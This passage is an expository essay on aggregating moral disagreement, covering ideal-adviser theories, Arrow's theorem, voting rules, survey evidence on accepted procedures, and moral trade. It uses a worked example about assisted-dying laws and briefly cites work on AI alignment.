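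Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers a version of this problem about moral truth itself. On ideal-adviser accounts, moral facts depend on what a group of advisers would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. These accounts explain how ordinary people can be wrong about morality, since they are not completely rational, informed or impartial. They also explain why people's moral beliefs tend to move them to act, because most people care what someone like themselves would want after thinking calmly with good information. If every adviser prefers the narrow law to the ban, the narrow law is morally better. But if the advisers rank the laws differently, defenders of these accounts have to specify which moral facts follow, and Adler found that they had hardly discussed this. Since the advisers have all the time and training anyone could want, any difficulties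 in aggregating their preferences would remain even after everyone had reflected.

### Whether ideal advisers would agree

The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully informed, rational people must agree in their preferences. He thinks part of what we mean by a rational desire is that the person has a justification for it that others could recognize. Adler reconstructs the argument with two advisers who have the same full information and know each other's preferences. If they were Ana and Cleo, Ana would see that Cleo knows everything she knows, reasons just as well and still prefers the wide law. She could not then think her own preference was justifiable to Cleo, so she could not keep it and be fully rational.

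Adler replies that this works only if a justification must not mention the person who gives it. Someone can prefer Renaissance painting because it suits the tastes she has had since childhood, and a friend with different tastes can accept that justification without sharing the preference. Moral preferences may be similar. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality, because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Her reasoning is impartial and coherent. Many philosophers and economists since Hume have held that rationality requires only coherence, and on that view Sarah and a well-informed opponent could disagree forever.

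Smith also suggests that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts. Adler sees no independent reason to believe this. Most people notice moral disagreement around them and still make moral claims, so they evidently don't think disagreement rules out moral facts.

Another option is to say that what is right for each person depends on her own idealised preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt considered this for the possibility that rational people would support different moral codes. Smith objects that what is right for someone would then depend on the desires she happened to start with, which are arbitrary. The group would also still have no common answer.

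### Arrow's theorem

If the advisers can disagree, some rule has to turn their rankings into one. Condorcet had studied majority voting in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow instead considered a whole class of rules at once and asked which of them meet certain conditions. In plain words, the conditions are these:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of coherent individual rankings.
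- **Completeness.** For any two options, the result says that one is better or that they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers A to B, then A is better than B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether A is better than B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.
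- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all six when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. Majority rule fails transitivity, as the cycle among Ana, Ben and Cleo showed.

A rule that declares the three laws equally good might seem sensible, since each has as much support as the others. But suppose Ben and Cleo then change their rankings as follows.

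| | Original ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban, narrow, wide | Ban, narrow, wide |
| Ben | Narrow, wide, ban | Narrow, ban, wide |
| Cleo | Wide, ban, narrow | Ban, wide, narrow |

Nobody has changed their preference between the ban and the narrow law, or between the narrow law and the wide one, so independence requires both ties to remain. Transitivity then requires the ban to tie with the wide law. But all three people now prefer the ban to the wide law, so weak Pareto requires the ban to be better. The rule cannot satisfy all of these conditions. Letting Ana settle every comparison would avoid the contradiction but would make her a dictator.

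### When one adviser can block a comparison

An ideal-adviser theorist can give up completeness more easily than a parliament can. A parliament has to end up with some law, but two options may be morally incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Unlike a tie, incomparability is not transitive, so the ban can be incomparable with the narrow law, and the narrow law with the wide one, while the ban is better than the wide law. This removes the contradiction in the example.

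Adler shows that this freedom helps less than it seems to. He strengthens non-dictatorship into a requirement that all advisers count equally. This is reasonable if their preferences determine the moral facts, but if the preferences were only evidence of an independent truth, better judges might deserve more weight. He also requires that one option is at least as good as another if every adviser thinks so. If there are more than two options and every combination of rankings is possible, only one rule satisfies these two requirements together with weak Pareto and independence. Under this rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser thinks so.

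For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this rule makes all three laws incomparable. If all three people ranked last a fourth law that let relatives make the request, the rule would rank that law below each of the others. In a larger group, the rule would seldom produce even that limited ranking. If each of 500 advisers has only an independent one in 100 chance of dissenting on a comparison, the chance that none of them dissents is less than 1 per cent.

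In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) found the same weakness in a related problem. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, but it is hard to explain why if a person's well-being depends only on how far her own preferences are satisfied. Some philosophers and economists appeal to "extended" preferences, such as a preference for being Victoria in her circumstances over being the slave in his. People may differ in these preferences too, so a rule is needed to aggregate them. Greaves and Lederman call a rule "spineless" if every individual can veto every comparison. They prove that even without completeness, and with a weaker version of unrestricted domain, any rule that satisfies independence and a few other plausible conditions is spineless. Under such a rule, if one rational and informed person regarded education as a curse, a life with more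 of it would not count as better than an otherwise identical life with less. They think that almost any two lives would then be incomparable.

A theorist could try to avoid this by arguing that ideal advisers could not have certain combinations of rankings. Adler imagines three options that are identical except that nobody tortures any babies in the first, someone tortures ten in the second and someone tortures 100,000 in the third. It is hard to believe that any ideal adviser would prefer the third. If the advisers' possible rankings on some question all fit a single line, as Cleo's came to do after discussion, an odd number of advisers can use majority rule without risking a cycle.

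But Adler also thinks the rule should give matching results for any two questions on which the advisers' rankings follow the same pattern. Otherwise something besides their preferences would help determine the moral facts. He then needs to assume only that, for each number of options, there is some question on which every combination of rankings is possible. How to rank a physical injury, a loss of liberty and a period of suffering might be such a question. If so, the Unanimity Rule must apply there and, by consistency, to every other question with three options, including those on which majority rule would have worked.

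A defender of majority rule could dispute this last step. Whether the advisers' rankings might form a cycle on a given question is a fact about their preferences, or at least about the preferences they could have. So someone who uses majority rule where cycles are impossible and a more cautious rule elsewhere is not obviously relying on anything besides preferences. Adler's requirement is attractive, but the argument depends heavily on it.

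### Counting how strongly people care

Both theorems treat a mild preference and a passionate one alike. In principle, people could reveal the strength of their preferences by choosing between gambles. Suppose Ana finds the narrow law exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the ban and a 20 per cent chance of the wide law. If the ban is worth 10 to her and the wide law 0, the narrow law is worth 8. The table gives scores of the same kind for the others.

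| | Ban | Narrow law | Wide law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 15 |

The narrow law wins, and the cycle is gone. But Cleo's choices between gambles don't show that her scale should run from 0 to 10. Doubling all her scores would leave those choices the same, but the totals would become 14, 18 and 25, and the wide law would win. Her choices show how strong her preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to Ana's.

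Without that comparison, using strength of preference does not avoid the theorems as long as the rule keeps independence, a result Greaves and Lederman take from the economist Amartya Sen. When the rule compares the ban with the narrow law, independence allows it to use only Ana's scores for those two options, 10 and 8. Her scale is arbitrary, so stretching and shifting it can turn those scores into 10 and 0, or any other two numbers in the same order. The scores therefore add no information beyond their order, which the rule already had.

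So someone has to decide how the scales compare. One way is to give everyone the same distance between best and worst, as the table does. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct, has a chapter on "variance voting", which gives each theory's scores the same statistical spread. These methods are simple and look fair, but they treat everyone as having the same amount at stake. On assisted dying, a person who finds the question mildly interesting would count as much as one who considers it the most serious issue of her life. If the scales run between the best and worst options on the list, adding an option can also change everyone's scores, so the method loses independence.

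Adler doubts that there is anything for such numbers to measure. People talk easily about one person being much better off than another, but he thinks it would be odd to tell Ron to give his money to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because preventing hunger would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". He concludes that things can be morally better or worse, but not by degrees. That seems too quick, since people do say that torture is far worse than theft. Ana may well think the wide law much worse than the narrow one, and the narrow law only a little worse than the ban. However, this gives her only a scale of her own, with no way to convert between it and Cleo's.

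### Letting other options affect the result

The remaining option is to drop independence, which Greaves and Lederman recommend to anyone who wants to aggregate extended preferences. They know of no positive argument for the condition in their setting. Adler finds it more appealing. If a government is choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that gives them more freedom, it would be odd if which one is better depended on whether a third policy, about health, was also being considered. He nevertheless allows that someone who saw how little the Unanimity Rule can compare might reasonably give up independence to avoid that rule, using reflective equilibrium to revise the conditions themselves.

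The Borda count is the best-known rule that violates independence. With three options, each person gives three points to their favourite, two to the next and one to the last, and the group ranks the options by total. Ana, Ben and Cleo's original rankings give each option six points. After Ben and Cleo change their minds as in the earlier table, the ban has eight, the narrow law six and the wide law four. The ban has moved ahead of the narrow law although nobody changed which of the two they prefer, which independence forbids.

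This becomes awkward if someone adds a harsher ban, with long prison sentences for anyone who helps a person die. Suppose everyone considers it worse than the ordinary ban, but Ana and Cleo still prefer it to the narrow law.

| | Four points | Three points | Two points | One point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Harsher ban | Narrow law | Wide law |
| Ben | Narrow law | Wide law | Ban | Harsher ban |
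| Cleo | Wide law | Ban | Harsher ban | Narrow law |

The ban now wins with nine points, against eight for the wide law and seven for the narrow one. The three people's opinions of the original laws haven't changed since those laws tied, so somebody has produced a winner by adding an option that no one would choose. Because the rule lacks independence in Arrow's sense, the result depends on an irrelevant influence and is therefore unreliable in the wider sense.

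Greaves and Lederman also object that the Borda count gives too much weight to an option's mere position in a person's ranking. They think a second rule, named after John Kemeny and Peyton Young, is a better starting point. It adopts the group ranking that overrules the fewest individual preferences between pairs of options. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this produces another three-way tie, this time between their own rankings. Their disagreement is symmetrical, so no rule could break the tie without favouring a person or an option.

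Real groups are rarely so symmetrical. In a group of 100, suppose 40 people rank the laws as Ana does, 35 as Ben does and 25 as Cleo does. The majority preferences still form a cycle, because the ban beats the narrow law by 65 to 35, the narrow law beats the wide one by 75 to 25, and the wide law beats the ban by 60 to 40. The Kemeny-Young rule puts the ban first, because Ana's ranking conflicts with only 120 individual preferences and every other ranking conflicts with at least 130. The Borda count puts the narrow law first, with 210 points to the ban's 205. Both rules are reasonable, so even a group that had reflected perfectly could get a different law depending on which rule it had adopted.

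Greaves and Lederman do not claim to have a finished solution, and their recommendation suits ideal advisers better than voters. A familiar argument for independence is that rules without it reward people for lying. They answer that this doesn't matter in their case, because well-being depends on people's actual preferences, not the ones they report. But a country would have to rely on reports. If only six of Ana's 40 allies falsely ranked the narrow law last, the ban would win the Borda count by 205 points to 204.

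### Agreeing on a procedure

None of these rules settles what Ana and Cleo should do if they disagree about the rule as well as the law. But Ana might accept a law she thinks is wrong because of how her country chose it. Millions of people obey laws they voted against, though they may do so as much out of habit and fear of the police as out of respect for the vote.

Researchers put the idea to about 1,000 Americans in an online survey. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most said they would keep their view even if some fact the researchers considered relevant were different. For example, most of those who thought early abortion acceptable said they would still think so if there were strong evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief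 in the next ten years.

The researchers then described seven ways to arrive at a good social policy:

1. a representative body, such as an elected government, creates it
2. a team of world-class experts creates it
3. it maximises happiness
4. most people consent to it
5. the respondent's friends and family agree with it
6. it comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
7. it results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

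Respondents said how far they agreed with each in four scenarios. The first gave no details of the society. The second described a future society in which everyone is far cleverer than anyone alive today, has all their physical needs met, considers every perspective and wants to find the best solution. In the last two, that society reached the opposite of the respondent's view, first on an unspecified moral question and then on abortion.

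Support for the proposals was highest in the ideal society scenario and fell when the scenario contradicted the respondent's view, most of all on abortion. Even then, people on average agreed more than they disagreed with six of the seven proposals, all except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular. Support for thinking about the issue for a long time was nearly the same in the ideal society scenario as in the one without details, perhaps because people expect long thought to improve anyone's views. If these answers are sincere, many people who would never give up their opinion on abortion would accept a policy that went against it.

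The researchers rightly regard this as only mild evidence. They recruited people who do small paid tasks online, and the sample did not represent the country. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise support for all seven procedures. On average, people expected each procedure to bring policy closer to their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to support the procedures more. The correlations were below 0.5, which suggests that this expectation doesn't fully explain the support. Most respondents also rated the time and depth of their own moral thinking as average or better, so they may have found it hard to take seriously a society of brilliant people who had thought longer and concluded that the respondents were wrong.

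Respondents could agree that a good policy is one that comes from a certain procedure without promising to obey it, and none of them stood to lose anything. Maximising happiness is also a standard for judging policies, not a procedure, because people would still have to find out which policy met it. Even with an average above the midpoint, a large minority might refuse to accept the result, and on abortion that minority could be the people most likely to resist. It would be more informative to have residents of a town choose a procedure for a real dispute and apply it, then ask the losing side a year later whether they still accept the result.

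### Disagreement about procedures

The respondents approved of several procedures, and these can give different answers. For example, experts might favour the wide law after a long debate, while an elected parliament might keep the ban. The group then needs a way to choose between these procedures, and people may disagree about that too. If every procedure needs another to justify it, the group can never finish justifying its choice.

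Asking people to choose a procedure instead of a law sometimes leaves the disagreement unchanged. The order of pairwise votes decides which law Ana, Ben and Cleo get, so if they care only about the outcome, they will rank the orders exactly as they rank the laws. The majority cycle then reappears among the orders.

A procedure also isn't justified just because a group using it would vote to keep it, since the group may simply keep whichever procedure it had first. Suppose 60 people in 100 want to decide moral questions by simple majority and 40 want to require two-thirds. If the group already uses simple majorities, it will vote 60 to 40 to keep them. If it already requires two-thirds, the 60 will fall short of the 67 votes they need to change the rule.

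People may also disagree more deeply about what a procedure is for. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Mulligan distinguishes two ways to settle political disputes. In the first, nobody is right or wrong, and the aim is to treat the people who disagree fairly. In the second, some answers are correct, and the aim is the good of the community that will live with the decision. Someone who thinks of assisted dying in the first way will want every view to count equally, while someone who thinks of it in the second way might reasonably want to give good judges more weight, if anyone could identify them. Ana and Cleo could therefore disagree about the procedure because they disagree about whether their dispute has a right answer, which philosophers have not settled either.

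Still, the regress is less damaging in practice than in logic, because people usually know less about how a procedure will turn out than about what they think of a particular law. If Ana, Ben and Cleo choose one procedure for the next 50 moral questions, none of them can tell who will win most often, so each has some reason to pick a rule they could accept when they lose. They may also value a procedure for reasons other than its results, such as letting everyone speak. They are therefore more likely to agree on a procedure than on a single law, though this would not satisfy someone who considers one of the 50 questions more important than all the others.

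A group also does not need to fully justify its procedure before using it. Britain's Parliament can vote on assisted dying, or vote to hold a referendum or set up a citizens' assembly, although no one alive originally chose the system. Starting from existing procedures favours whoever benefits from them, but it also lets people improve the procedures one at a time, as Nadia might take small steps towards a better version of herself. Some would reject any result reached this way, and by Estlund's standard a procedure is unjustified if a single qualified point of view rejects it. But if that standard applied without limit, one objection could block any procedure, as under the Unanimity Rule.

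### Fair principles, compromise and trade

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues for building AI around fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Agreeing on such principles is a middle level between agreeing on an answer and agreeing on a voting rule. People might find these principles in what their moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. They might also ask, as Rawls did, what they would choose if they did not know who they were going to be.

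If Ana, Ben and Cleo tried this, each would have to imagine that they might turn out to be a patient in unbearable pain, a disabled person whose family finds them a burden, or a doctor who believes that killing is always wrong. They would probably all want honest information for patients, a right for doctors to refuse to take part and severe penalties for anyone who pressures a patient. This agreement would be useful because it would rule out the law that lets relatives make the request. But it may not settle whether to have a ban, a narrow law or a wide one, because people who don't know who they will be can still disagree about how to weigh a few unwanted deaths against many painful ones. They may also disagree about whether this kind of ignorance is fair. Ana could reply that her belief about killing is the very thing in dispute, so she shouldn't have to set it aside as a bias, as she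 would her income.

Compromise is less demanding, since each person can keep her own view of what is right and give way on part of it. But a middle position on a single question works as a compromise only if people see it as partly satisfying them. Cleo ranks the narrow law last, even though it looks like the natural compromise because it lies between the other two.

They can find more compromises if they combine questions. Suppose the ban is in force and hospices are short of money. Cleo proposes a package that would adopt the wide law, fund hospices generously and let any hospital refuse to take part. Ana still thinks the wide law is wrong, but she may prefer the package to the present situation if she believes that good hospices would save more people from despair than the law would lead to an early death. Ben and Cleo prefer it too. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such exchanges moral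 trade, because they are possible only when the parties' moral views differ.

Such a trade doesn't require anyone to compare the strength of Ana's feelings with Cleo's, because each person compares the two packages by her own standards. Even the Unanimity Rule ranks the new package above the old one. The rule can compare very little when people vote on one question at a time, but it is more useful when they look for combinations that everybody prefers.

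However, trade depends heavily on where the parties start. While the ban is in force, Cleo has to offer something to change it, and if the wide law were already in force, Ana would have to do so. A fair principle is supposed to prevent that advantage from deciding the result. Some people will also refuse to trade. If Ana thinks the wide law permits murder, she may hold that no amount of hospice money could justify her agreeing to it, and a rule that rewards flexible people will tend to give her less than her conviction deserves. A patient or disabled neighbour whom the law affects may have no part in the negotiation.

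People might also exploit one another's consciences. Someone who knows how much Ana cares about dying patients could threaten to cut hospice funding, which he would otherwise have left alone, unless she drops her opposition. She might then prefer to give in, but the outcome would be worse by her own values than if he had never made the threat. The parties could limit this by comparing every offer with what each would have done if there were nobody to bargain with, though that is often hard to establish.

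William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the same possibilities for humanity's long-term future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. They see more hope in partial convergence, where some people do and trade with everyone else. They too warn that threats could destroy much of the gain from such trade. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay on which values AI should have, likewise cautions against expecting universal moral agreement and favors diverse systems that cooperate and watch one another.

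People still need to reflect before they trade. Nadia has never asked herself whether she cares about the narrow law's six-month limit. If someone offered her a shorter bus route in return for dropping it, she might accept, and then realize after a month's thought that the limit was the only thing protecting people like her mother. A trade made without reflection can please everyone at the time and still leave some of them worse off by the standards they would hold after reflecting. The parties could agree to reopen the trade after a few years, but Cleo would offer less for a law that Ana might soon ask to reverse.
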